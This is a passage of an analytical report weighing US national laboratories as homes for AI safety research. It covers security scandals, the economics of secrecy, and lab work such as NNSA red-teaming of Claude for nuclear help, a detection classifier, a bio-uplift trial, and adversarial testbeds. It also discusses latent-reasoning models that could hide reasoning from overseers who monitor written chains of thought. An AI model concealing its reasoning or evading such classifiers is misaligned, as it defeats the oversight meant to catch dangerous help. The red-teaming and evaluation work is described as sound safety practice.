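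Energy Secretary Bill Richardson responded by creating a task force on racial profiling. The task force had 19 senior members from the government and its contractors, including Yvonne Lee of the US Commission on Civil Rights, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Report* (2000). Lee and two senior department officials visited all three weapons laboratories in June 1999. The task force collected many reports of biased treatment.

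The department's inspector general later found that officials had not used racial profiling in deciding on security clearances for scientists of Asian descent (Glanz, 2001, *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs*). This seemed to contradict much of the task force's work, though the two inquiries differed somewhat in scope. Officials could have handled clearances fairly while managers and colleagues treated people badly in other ways. The task force's evidence is better for judging whether scientists would want to work at a laboratory, and the inspector general's for judging whether they could get a clearance.

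Academic groups called for a boycott of the weapons laboratories, and Salon's *Secret costs* (2000) cited a New York Times report that fewer Asian and Asian American scientists were applying for or accepting jobs at Los Alamos. The fall in applications and the boycott's part in it are both hard to measure, since some applicants may have preferred other employers during the technology boom.

All three laboratories offered to change how they hired and promoted staff if two Asian American groups ended the boycott, according to CBS News' *Wen Ho Lee Backlash At Weapons Labs*. The head of the NNSA, General John Gordon, told the laboratories to develop a better way to resolve complaints about diversity, starting with those of Asian and Pacific Islander employees. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Workshop set for NNSA labs to develop new framework for resolving diversity* announced a joint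 meeting in Albuquerque for this purpose.

Ling-chi Wang, a Berkeley professor who led the campaign, was still urging Asian Americans not to apply in June 2002, though he hoped to end the boycott soon, according to *UC professor again urges Asian Americans to abstain from working at Lawrence* (Scharfenberg, 2002). A secretary's signature could lift the moratorium, an official restriction, for one person, but the laboratories spent years trying to repair their reputation among Asian American scientists. AI safety teams also recruit from a field with many researchers of Chinese origin, so they would have reason to worry about a similar loss of trust.

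### The polygraph programme

The Department of Energy had long used polygraphs to investigate particular incidents. In March 1999 it also began using them to screen employees, starting with about 800 people in high-risk programmes. That August it proposed testing 3,000. Congress then extended the programme to 13,000 employees, and expanded it again in 2000 even though Energy Secretary Richardson had said that 800 would be enough. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

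Scientists at the laboratories objected that polygraph tests did not work. In October 1999 a group of senior scientists and engineers at Sandia National Laboratories examined the evidence and found no adequate scientific basis for assuming that the tests could tell subversives from other employees (*Polygraphs and Security*, 1999). The Department of Energy asked the National Academies for an independent review, which reached a similar conclusion in 2003.

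Polygraph screening is difficult because spies are rare. Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and the test correctly identifies 90 percent of the spies and 90 percent of the loyal staff. This is a fairly generous assumption, since the polygraph industry's trade association claims 80 to 98 percent accuracy.

Spies flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9.

Loyal employees flagged: 9,990 × 0.1 = 999.

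Fewer than one in a hundred people who failed the polygraph would be spies. Examiners could set a higher bar for failure, but they would then miss more spies. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the National Academies' committee, called the polygraph a "blunt instrument" in the Academies' *Polygraph testing too flawed for security screening*. Still, his committee accepted that the tests might deter some people from breaking the rules and persuade others to confess.

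In October 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs to screen people without a specific reason, though it kept some random testing. It estimated that this would cut the number of employees subject to testing from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. The correction came about three years after the National Academies published their report and more than seven years after screening began, which is longer than most research projects last.

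Open safety researchers without clearances would probably not have been tested, since the programme was aimed at people with access to sensitive information. A team evaluating nuclear weapons risks would have been much more likely to be tested. The episode also offers some encouragement about the weapons laboratories, because senior staff at Sandia put in writing that their sponsor's policy lacked a scientific basis. A safety team would need to do roughly the same if it found a serious fault in an AI model that the sponsor liked.

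### The Hamre commission

In May 2000 investigators discovered that two hard drives containing classified weapons information were missing at Los Alamos. The drives turned up more than a month later in an area investigators had already searched twice. That October Energy Secretary Bill Richardson set up the Commission on Science and Security, chaired by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary. Its 19 members came from science, the armed services, intelligence, law enforcement and universities.

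Richardson's successor, Spencer Abraham, kept the commission and asked it to look for ways to improve both security and science. Its task was broader than the Rudman panel's. According to the Department of Energy's *Commission on Science and Security Charter*, the members would assess what the department gained from scientific exchange and which kinds of collaboration best served its laboratories. They studied the whole laboratory system, including sites with no classified work, and visited laboratories to see how the rules worked in practice. They published their findings in May 2002. Government Executive's *Dysfunctional management at Energy undermines missions, says report* (2002) described the study as 18 months long.

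The Commission on Science and Security concluded that the department's policies put both its security and its science at risk. It met no scientist who thought protecting secrets was unimportant, and no security official who thought scientists should stop talking to outside colleagues. The two groups disagreed about which risks were serious and how much protection they justified. The department had no consistent method for deciding, so it spent money on security without considering how much research would be lost as a result.

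Hamre wrote more frankly in *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that security staff had stopped trusting scientists to protect secrets without detailed rules, while scientists had come to believe that many of the rules existed mainly to demonstrate compliance. Morale had fallen most at the three weapons laboratories, but the department had applied its new measures at every laboratory, including unclassified ones with very different needs.

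This weakens the case for the Office of Science laboratories as a refuge, because a scandal at Los Alamos could bring new rules to Berkeley even though Berkeley had no weapons secrets. The damage at the unclassified laboratories seems to have been milder, however. Hamre reported that foreign students there rose from 16 to 19 percent of total staff between 1996 and 2000. The figures stop too early to show a delayed effect, but they suggest that these laboratories could still attract foreign students in the first year or so after the scandal.

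The NNSA's separate chain of command does little to reduce this danger today when the Energy Secretary issues rules for the whole department. The new agency also complicated counterintelligence. Hamre's commission found two programmes, one for the NNSA and one for the rest of the department, with separate chiefs. Hamre thought the reforms after the Los Alamos scandals had made the department's management problems much worse.

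Several of the commission's recommendations would have directly benefited open research. The commission wanted laboratory directors to take responsibility for both science and security, and to use their own judgement about which foreign visitors on unclassified business needed screening in advance. It also wanted the department to protect its few highly sensitive activities closely and leave most other research alone. It asked the government to reaffirm Directive 189's protection of fundamental research and to stop using loosely defined labels for sensitive but unclassified information.

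The department said it had begun to implement 39 of the 45 recommendations, according to AIP. It listed a trial of biometric identification and better sharing of intelligence about terrorism among its accomplishments. These were reasonable security measures, but they would not have helped Thompson get his postdoctoral researcher back. Beginning to implement a recommendation is also not the same as completing it, and some of the recommendations that mattered most to open research had limited lasting effect. The laboratories still have to deal with controlled unclassified information and advance approval for many foreign visitors.

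### Later reviews

Three later reviews focused more on the NNSA's oversight of the weapons laboratories than on espionage. Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to study the management and quality of research at the three laboratories. In 2012 the council's committee reported that trust between the laboratories and the NNSA had broken down and that excessive oversight was getting in the way of good science. But the second part of the study, in 2013, found that the laboratories were still doing high-quality science and engineering.

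In 2014 a congressional panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, concluded that the NNSA's semi-autonomy had failed. The panel wanted to put the weapons programme back under the Energy Secretary's direct leadership, but Congress kept the NNSA as it was. A separate commission, which reported on all seventeen laboratories in 2015, urged the Energy Department to give them more freedom over how they did their work.

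The 2013 result is good evidence that a weapons laboratory can sustain strong research for years under heavy oversight. That would reassure a safety team worried about the quality of its colleagues. The result is weaker evidence about openness, because a laboratory can do excellent physics that few outsiders can check. The mission's long-term support also has limits. By 1994, after the Cold War ended, Livermore had lost about 800 weapons scientists and engineers, and its managers were looking for commercial uses for their technology.

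The panels relied heavily on interviews, documents and site visits. These methods can reveal that scientists and security staff distrust each other, but they are poor for estimating how many papers or collaborations the distrust prevented. Nobody compared similar open projects at the two kinds of laboratory before and after 1999, and none of the reviews examined AI safety. AI safety researchers might cope better than Thompson did, because they can share open-weight models without meeting in person. They might also do worse, because an AI model may be obsolete after a two-year delay, while a postponed materials experiment is usually still interesting.

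## Statistical studies of secrecy and restricted access

Economists have estimated how much research other fields lose to secrecy and restricted access by studying cases where access to knowledge changed suddenly for some researchers but not others. None of these studies compared AI safety research at the two kinds of laboratory. Their results are mainly useful for judging which restrictions do the most damage and to whom.

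### When research materials become easier to get

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch a gene on or off in one type of tissue, and oncomice are prone to cancer. Aghion (2016) explains in his lecture slides, *Économie de la science*, that researchers could not share Cre-lox mice without a costly licence. Oncomice were easier to get, but DuPont's terms restricted what researchers could do with them. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, persuaded DuPont to let academic researchers use both kinds under a simple, free licence.

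In *Of Mice and Academics* (2008), Murray, Aghion and colleagues measured the effect using difference-in-differences. Researchers who use a type of engineered mouse usually cite the paper that introduced it, so the team could compare citations to papers on DuPont's mice with citations to papers on mice that had always been freely available.

Suppose papers on the restricted mice averaged 10 citations a year before the agreements and 15 afterwards, while papers on the free mice went from 20 to 24. Citations to the restricted group grew by 50 percent, but they would probably have grown by 20 percent anyway, since citations to the free group did so without any change in access. The estimated effect of the agreements is therefore a 25 percent increase (1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25). The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have grown at the same rate without the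 agreements, which researchers can partly check by comparing growth in earlier years.

The real increase was about 30 percent overall, growing from 22 percent in the first few years to 43 percent later. Citations of a given mouse paper rose by 38 percent among senior scientists who had never cited it before and by 13 percent among those who had, though the smaller increase could have been chance. The citing papers also covered more new subjects.

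The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after access became freer. This is evidence against the objection that people will stop making tools they cannot control.

The main weakness is that the agreements affected only 130 of the 2,171 papers, and only 28 of those were about Cre-lox mice. When the researchers allowed for the possibility that these papers were already following a different trend, the immediate increase shrank to about 15 percent, followed by extra growth of about 5 percent a year. The difference between newcomers and earlier users also became much less clear. The benefit of access therefore looks real, but it probably built up gradually.

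Saved copies of a large AI model, like these mice, are expensive to make and useful to many people besides their makers. A host that lets a safety team release them could help researchers the team has never met. Livermore's requirement that outsiders find a staff scientist to sponsor them would be hardest on those same researchers. The host's openness should matter more for training experiments than for interpretability work on existing open-weight models, because anyone can already download those models.

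### When researchers lose contact with each other

Security rules can also separate a team from colleagues elsewhere. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies an extreme case of such separation, the First World War. From 1914, scientists in Allied countries such as Britain and France had little contact with scientists in Germany and the other Central Powers. Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or held them for one side only. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies.

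The researchers combined worldwide lists of university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals. They found that the share of citations going to recent work from the opposing side fell by about 85 percent, relative to citations of domestic work. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, so most scientists probably left out the new work because they did not know about it, rather than from spite.

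Losing access to foreign research also reduced what scientists produced. American biochemists had relied on leading research from the other side, while biologists had relied more on American research. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent after 1914, compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated work.

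Because the war could have hurt these scientists in other ways, Iaria and colleagues checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died at unusual rates. The results also held when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they allowed for changes affecting a whole field on one side of the war.

A forecast of a 30 percent loss would still be far too high for a weapons laboratory today, because a team at Los Alamos can read a public paper on the day it appears, whoever wrote it. The team would mainly lose unfinished results, shared code, advice and visits, but those losses could be serious if they involved the best groups in the field. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research suffered at least twice the loss of those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent, so the number of colleagues a rule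 keeps out may be a poor guide to the harm it does.

American investigations of scientists' ties with China are a more recent case and a closer match to the laboratories' present rules. A difference-in-differences study would compare researchers who had Chinese co-authors with similar researchers whose foreign co-authors worked elsewhere, before and after the investigations began. A fall in output could still have several causes. Researchers might have lost a collaborator, spent months answering questions, or dropped a project out of fear without being investigated themselves. The pandemic, which disrupted travel to China soon after the investigations began, would also complicate the comparison. A laboratory could reduce the fear by making its rules clearer, but it could not readmit a colleague whom the law excludes.

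### When the results themselves are secret

In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders during the Second World War, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber, and lifted most of those still in force on 30 November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to estimate how secrecy affected later inventions.

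Any one of four agencies could trigger a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift one early, which took two to six months. According to a 1945 account that Gross quotes, the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave an order in effect.

The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. This was because officials had chosen the important inventions for secrecy, not because secrecy had helped them, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would be badly misleading.

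Gross compared secret patents from early in World War II with those from near its end. Secret applications from 1940 and 1941 took about two and a half years longer to become patents than ordinary ones from the same field and year, while those from 1945 had almost no extra delay. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but did not make secret showed no similar pattern.

Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Most of the difference came from inventions that followed within three or four years, and then it faded. A generation of inventions that might have built on the secret work was missing, though other inventors had apparently not forgotten that work permanently.

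Secrecy had no detectable effect on government research contractors, possibly because they could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, so some work could continue among people the government trusted. Cleared experts testing AI models for nuclear knowledge might be able to continue their work in the same way. An interpretability team would be more like the firms without contracts, because many of the people who could use or correct its results would be outside the trusted group.

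Secrecy also achieved its purpose. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not spread unusually fast in books until 1945, when their use jumped. This result is a fair argument for strict review of methods for getting weapons advice out of a chatbot.

The citation record begins only in February 1947, so it misses some early follow-on work. Patent examiners added most of the citations, so the citations show how closely two inventions were related, not whether one inventor had learned from the other. A secrecy order hid a firm's invention but also delayed its patent rights, and the lost profits may explain part of the damage. Safety researchers who give their results away would not suffer that loss.

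Gross's comparison concerns two and a half years of secrecy, so it cannot show whether a release review of a few weeks would do any harm, even in a field that moves as fast as AI.

### How restrictions change the choice of topic

The larger the share of a firm's patent applications in a field that were made secret during the war, the more likely the firm was to stop patenting in that field afterwards. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and firms without government research contracts. It is hard to tell how many of the firms that stopped patenting also stopped inventing, though Gross thinks the pattern among small firms suggests that they did less research.

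If safety researchers reacted similarly, one withheld paper could lead a group to avoid testing AI systems' hacking skills for years. The laboratory's review records would show only that one refusal, because nobody would submit a second paper.

Murray and colleagues also set out a theory of when researchers should choose their own approach. Imagine a project with two stages that pays off only if both succeed. At each stage, a researcher may prefer a practical approach that could advance the project or an alternative that will not. An employer with the power to give orders always gets the practical approach, but has to pay researchers extra because they might have to do work they dislike. An academic employer pays less and accepts that some researchers will choose the alternative. The expected gain from a stage is:

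With orders: pW − R − (1 − a)z

With freedom: apW − R

Here W is the value of completing the stage, p is the chance that the practical approach works, and a is the chance that the researcher prefers it. R is the basic wage, and z measures how much a researcher dislikes doing the less enjoyable work. Giving orders is better only when pW exceeds z.

Suppose the finished project is worth 100, p is 0.5, a is 0.6, z is 30 and R is 2. At the last stage, orders yield 50 − 2 − 12 = 36 and freedom yields 30 − 2 = 28, so orders are better. Completing the first stage is therefore worth only 36, because the second stage still costs money and might fail. At the first stage, orders yield 18 − 2 − 12 = 4 and freedom yields 10.8 − 2 = 8.8, so freedom is better.

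Much interpretability research is at an early stage, when nobody knows which approach will be useful. A nuclear-knowledge test is closer to the last stage when its sponsor has already decided what to measure. The theory therefore gives a reason to let interpretability researchers set their own direction and to accept more control over the test. The mouse study fits this, since easier access led to work on new subjects, but it did not compare free researchers with directed ones. Neither kind of laboratory closely matches the academic employer in the theory. Programme managers influence research at both Argonne and Los Alamos, and LDRD is the closest either laboratory comes to academic freedom.

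Restrictions can also change who applies for a job. A safety group at a weapons laboratory might publish little because review slows it down, or because the researchers who care most about publishing take jobs elsewhere. A study would have to follow the same people before and after the rules changed to separate these explanations.

### What can be counted at the laboratories

Simple counts cannot separate those explanations, but they show large differences. The National Laboratories' 2023 profiles can be used to compare the number of outside researchers using each site's facilities with the size of its staff.

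| Laboratory | Staff | Facility users | Users per 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 3,800 | 16,350 | 430 |
| Argonne | 4,000 | 7,135 | 178 |
| Oak Ridge | 6,500 | 3,672 | 56 |
| Los Alamos | 11,600 | 1,109 | 10 |

Berkeley had more than 40 times as many users per employee as Los Alamos. But many Los Alamos employees make weapons parts or do other work that would never involve an outside researcher. Weapons account for 84 percent of the laboratory's requested 2026 budget. If they also occupied 84 percent of its staff, about 1,860 people would remain, and the laboratory would have 60 users for every 100 of them, slightly more than Oak Ridge. This adjustment is crude, because some employees paid by the weapons programme also do open research and Oak Ridge does secret work too. Still, it suggests that the open part of Los Alamos may be much less unusual than the whole laboratory.

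Publication counts have the same problem. A hypothetical Office of Science laboratory with 4,000 staff might publish 2,000 papers a year, and a weapons laboratory with 10,000 staff might publish 2,500. The weapons laboratory publishes more papers but only half as many per employee. If only 4,000 of its employees do work they are allowed to publish, though, those employees produce about 63 papers per 100 people, compared with 50 at the Office of Science laboratory. This last comparison is more relevant to a safety researcher deciding whether to join an unclassified group. Dividing by budget instead of staff can be even more misleading, since a weapons laboratory's budget includes expensive production work.

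The share of papers supported by LDRD is also hard to interpret. A high share at a weapons laboratory could mean that its director strongly supports open science, or that its other sponsors pay for very little publishable work. At an Office of Science laboratory, ordinary research programmes also pay for publishable work, so a lower LDRD share would not suggest weaker support for open science. Many papers have more than one source of funding, so crediting LDRD with the whole of every paper it helped fund would exaggerate its contribution.

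The number of postdoctoral researchers per 100 research staff may be a better guide to openness, because most postdocs need published papers to get their next job. For AI, a count of papers at the main machine-learning conferences would be more specific, but it should separate work led by the laboratory from university papers with one laboratory co-author. It should also separate research on how AI systems behave from the use of AI in physics or chemistry, because a laboratory that trained many models to predict the properties of metals could otherwise appear to be a centre of AI safety research.

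## AI safety work already done at each kind of laboratory

In the weapons laboratories' best-known AI safety project, nuclear experts at the NNSA spent a year testing Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The fullest public account of the work is a company web page, so a count of papers would mostly miss it. By contrast, a team led from universities trained a language model on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge, an Office of Science laboratory, and released the paper, code, training data and model. Two of the team's nine members worked at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, so weapons laboratory staff have also contributed to open work.

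### Nuclear tests of Claude

Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could give someone dangerous technical help with a nuclear weapon, but it could not find out alone because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. NNSA staff therefore red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, trying to draw harmful answers from it. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partners were also looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings.

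After a year of testing, the partners built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. The NNSA first listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into the classifier. They then generated artificial test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples that the NNSA supplied. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly, and Anthropic adjusted it and repeated the test. Using artificial prompts protected both the NNSA's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's users.

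In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, had flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. These figures reveal something about the test. If every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, the share of harmful prompts must have been:

(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 73 percent.

A set of 300 prompts would contain about 219 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and only 81 harmless ones. The classifier flagged none of the harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but one that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about an 8 percent chance of the same result. Harmful conversations also make up a much smaller share of real traffic than of the test. If people held 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 dangerous ones, a false-alarm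 rate of 1 percent would produce 1,000 false alarms and about 95 correct ones. The polygraph programme had the same difficulty because spies are rare.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a portion of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. It therefore seems useful as a first filter, though its accuracy figure is weak evidence of how often a flag is right in practice.

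Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic's account omits the NNSA's red-teaming results, the list of warning signs, and the names of the credited "DOE national laboratories". The company planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other AI developers may learn more than the public does. There is good reason to keep the warning signs secret, since they would help someone evade the classifier. But the NNSA could perhaps say whether newer versions of Claude gave more dangerous help than older ones without revealing weapons knowledge, so withholding that comparison is harder to justify.

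### The Los Alamos biology study

Los Alamos published far more about its work with OpenAI. In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study of whether AI could help people carry out biological tasks in a real laboratory. Earlier tests had found that GPT-4 helped slightly with written tasks related to biological threats. But a person who can describe an experiment may still fail at it, because much laboratory skill comes from practice. The new study would use GPT-4o, which handles images and speech as well as text.

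In early trials, volunteers found the video and audio distracting and mostly went back to text. They also repeatedly got instructions from the model to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The researchers therefore changed the plan and used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, with text alone in the final study.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. The task was harmless but used skills that could be useful to someone who intended harm. Half of the volunteers could use o1 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. The work took three days, and each day's step depended on the one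 before.

| Stage of the first attempt | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Completed day two | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed the whole task | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The difference could easily be luck, even though it looks large. If o1 had no effect, the same four people would have succeeded whichever group they joined. There are 210 ways to choose which four of the ten succeed, and in 55 of them at least three are in the o1 group. Chance alone would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to o1 about 26 percent of the time.

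The gap narrowed after the second attempts, but it is unclear by how much. One more person in the o1 group succeeded, for a total of four. The paper also reports one more success in the other group, which would make two, but gives that group's total as three. Experts had helped volunteers who got stuck, so the final totals are a poor measure of how much the AI helped.

Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for a statistically significant result and call it a pilot. They found the task too easy, since people without AI could mostly do it, and suggest making later tests harder with time limits or mislabelled samples. They also think such studies should focus on how AI helps or misleads people, since very few of these studies will ever have enough volunteers for formal statistics.

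This last argument is only partly convincing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that it describes as the largest and longest of its kind. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, and the researchers warn that good scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much a model helps with laboratory work. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, so neither reliably shows what the newest models can do.

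LDRD funded the Los Alamos study, and OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked. The study needed no supercomputer because the volunteers typed questions to ChatGPT. The paper describes the design, the results and the ways the AI misled people, and does not mention any classified findings. It is good evidence that scientists at a weapons laboratory can publish an inconclusive study of a partner's product and report the product's faults.

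The laboratory's publicity was less careful than the paper. In July 2025, five months before the paper's date, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) stated that the findings showed ways AI could raise novices' skills. The paper claims only that the results are consistent with such an effect. The project took about 17 months from announcement to paper. Planning, recruitment and writing could account for most of that time, and it is unclear how much release review added.

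### Livermore's work on trustworthy AI

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory approaches AI safety mainly as a problem of reliability. Its *AI at LLNL* describes AI as support for the NNSA's mission and mentions an emphasis on "trust, validation and responsible use". The research it highlights includes a camera system that measures 3D-printed parts, a team of AI agents that sets up and repairs supercomputer jobs, and an agent system that plans and builds graphics from scientific data. People check what the two agent systems produce.

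In projects like these, trust means that the measurement is accurate or the simulation runs properly. Everyone who uses AI in engineering needs that, including weapons scientists. But it is a narrower concern than whether a model would mislead its developers, and a team could make an inspection system very reliable without learning much about whether models mislead. Livermore also leads ten of the first-phase Genesis Mission projects and contributes to 19 others. The ten range from fusion to biology and quantum technology, with no separate heading for AI safety.

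The laboratory's Mjölnir AI Testbed, which serves the energy sector, is closer to safety research. Utilities, grid operators, equipment sellers and researchers can upload an AI model and attack it to see how easily someone could manipulate it or extract private information from it. They can also compare it with alternatives under the same attacks. For example, a grid operator choosing between two forecasting models could learn that the slightly more accurate one was much easier to fool.

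A civilian office pays for this work. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports that Livermore built the testbed with the Energy Department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response, which is separate from the NNSA. The office wanted to protect the grid and hired a laboratory with the right skills, so Livermore's weapons mission is a poor explanation for the choice of topic.

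Results from the testbed may not often become public. A utility that found a serious weakness in a model it was already using would have good reason not to disclose it until it had a replacement, and the seller would probably prefer that too. These are ordinary commercial motives, and they would apply equally if the testbed were at Argonne.

### Oak Ridge and Argonne

Oak Ridge's main AI safety group, the Center for AI Security Research (CAISER), also concentrates on attacks. It built Lantern, an interactive tool for studying attacks on AI models, and has been preparing a second tool, Photon, to assess large numbers of models. Edmon Begoli, the centre's director, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that a single assessment can take people months, which is too slow for an agency that has to deploy something within a month. His team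 uses Oak Ridge's large computers to speed up assessments.

CAISER is at an Office of Science laboratory, but its partners include the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory, and DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research. Some of these agencies may be unwilling to publish weaknesses that they have not yet fixed.

Begoli said that "we still don't fully understand how AI models make decisions", and that people have to understand a model's weaknesses before they can claim to deploy it safely. An interpretability researcher would agree, but at CAISER they would probably have to start from a weakness that a security agency cared about, and might find it difficult to spend a year on a strange pattern with no obvious use to an attacker.

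Argonne is harder to judge because its model-building consortium is so new. Its sponsor, the Office of Science, wants models that help scientists, so the consortium's evaluators will probably begin by checking whether the models are scientifically accurate. This work could be useful to safety researchers if the consortium releases its tests and early versions of its models, but much less so if the evaluators report only to the model builders.

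Both kinds of laboratory also test AI for other agencies. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes special computing systems at seven laboratories, ranging from a single processor to hundreds of nodes. Teams use them to red-team AI models for risks that include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and harm to the economy and society. Some systems are available for open research, while others hold controlled or classified data.

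### A language model trained on Frontier

The clearest example of open work on an Office of Science machine is a language model called Huginn. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) used it to study whether a model could improve its answers by doing more calculation internally, without writing out its reasoning. The project was not designed as safety research, but its subject matters to safety researchers because they often read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and a model that reasons internally gives them less to read.

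Huginn has only eight layers. Two layers convert the text into internal numbers, four form a block that can run repeatedly, and two turn the result into a prediction of the next word. If the middle block runs 32 times, the calculation is as deep as in a model with 132 layers:

2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132.

The researchers varied the number of repetitions at random during training so that Huginn would learn to work with few or many. On a test of school mathematics, it solved none of the problems with one repetition and between 35 and 42 percent with 32, depending on how strict the grading was about answer format. Overall, the model roughly matched an early open model with twice as many parameters but did worse than newer ones.

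The researchers also examined Huginn's internal numbers, which soon settled for many words but moved in loops or drifted steadily in one direction for others. When the team gave Huginn an unsafe question, the numbers for its key words took especially long to settle. Nobody yet knows whether patterns like this could warn of dangerous reasoning. Other researchers can investigate because the team released the model, all the training data, the training code, and some of the copies saved during training.

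Brian Bartoldson and Bhavya Kailkhura of Livermore, a weapons laboratory, helped to build this fully documented language model on an Oak Ridge machine, with computer time from an INCITE award. Of their seven coauthors, six were at the University of Maryland and the lead author was in Tübingen, Germany. Livermore presumably reviewed the paper before its release, but that cannot have caused much delay, because most of the training took place in early December 2024 and the paper appeared in February 2025.

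Their computing needs were fairly modest. The main run used 4,096 processors, or 512 Frontier nodes, and handled 1 million to 1.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At that speed, 795 billion tokens take 184 to 221 hours, or about 94,000 to 113,000 node-hours. That is less than twice what the university team in the earlier example requested from Oak Ridge, though it excludes failed attempts and a second model trained for comparison.

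Because the team shared Frontier with other users, it trained the model in 21 sessions of up to 12 hours, using a method that let it add sessions whenever time became available. It had the resources for only one full-sized run. Two earlier attempts had failed. In the first, the model's internal state became the same for every word, and in the second, the model learned to ignore the repetitions. The paper describes both failures, which should help other groups avoid them.

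A single run is weak evidence about the method, since another run might have turned out differently. But other researchers have discussed it. *RecurTrace* (2026) lists the paper among those published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each repetition slows the model and, in standard software, uses more memory. Such outside criticism is one of the main things a safety team would want from open publication.

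### What staff at Los Alamos think about AI risk

Open publication is of little use to a team if nobody at its laboratory is interested in the problem. Joshua Keating visited Los Alamos in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) and found the researchers remarkably calm about the more extreme risks of AI. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told him that he had no estimate of the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe. Fairchild said that he and his colleagues "don't talk about it" and that he did not believe most of them had an estimate either.

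Other staff made similar remarks. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, said the laboratory was not building Skynet, the hostile AI of the Terminator films, and a physicist who uses AI to run a particle accelerator called the technology "just more math". People at the laboratory also likened those who fear AI catastrophe to the wartime scientists who worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Van der Weij quotes this passage of the article in a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk.

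These comments come from a handful of people on one visit, not a survey, and the laboratory presumably had some say in whom Keating met. Fairchild was also talking about one particular question, and a scientist can work hard on biological misuse without guessing at the odds of global catastrophe. Los Alamos National Laboratory had set up a group to assess AI risks by mid-2024. Earl Lawrence, who leads its largest AI project for science, has said that there are "scary parts of this technology" that the laboratory understands better than most.

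An alignment researcher studying whether models could deceive their developers needs colleagues who think the idea is worth arguing about, even if they argue against it. The comments suggest that at Los Alamos this researcher would probably find excellent critics of a biology protocol or code, but perhaps fewer people who had thought about why anyone would do the research. Keating did not make the same visit to Oak Ridge or Argonne, where scientists might well have given him the same answers.

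Los Alamos has the weights of a leading closed model, which open laboratories usually lack. According to passages that van der Weij quotes, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal cases containing the weights of o3. Researchers there could in principle study the inside of the model, which is impossible through an ordinary chatbot account. However, OpenAI's agreement may not allow this, and any study of the model on Venado's classified network would be difficult to publish.

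### Executive Order 14409 and the civilian testing centre

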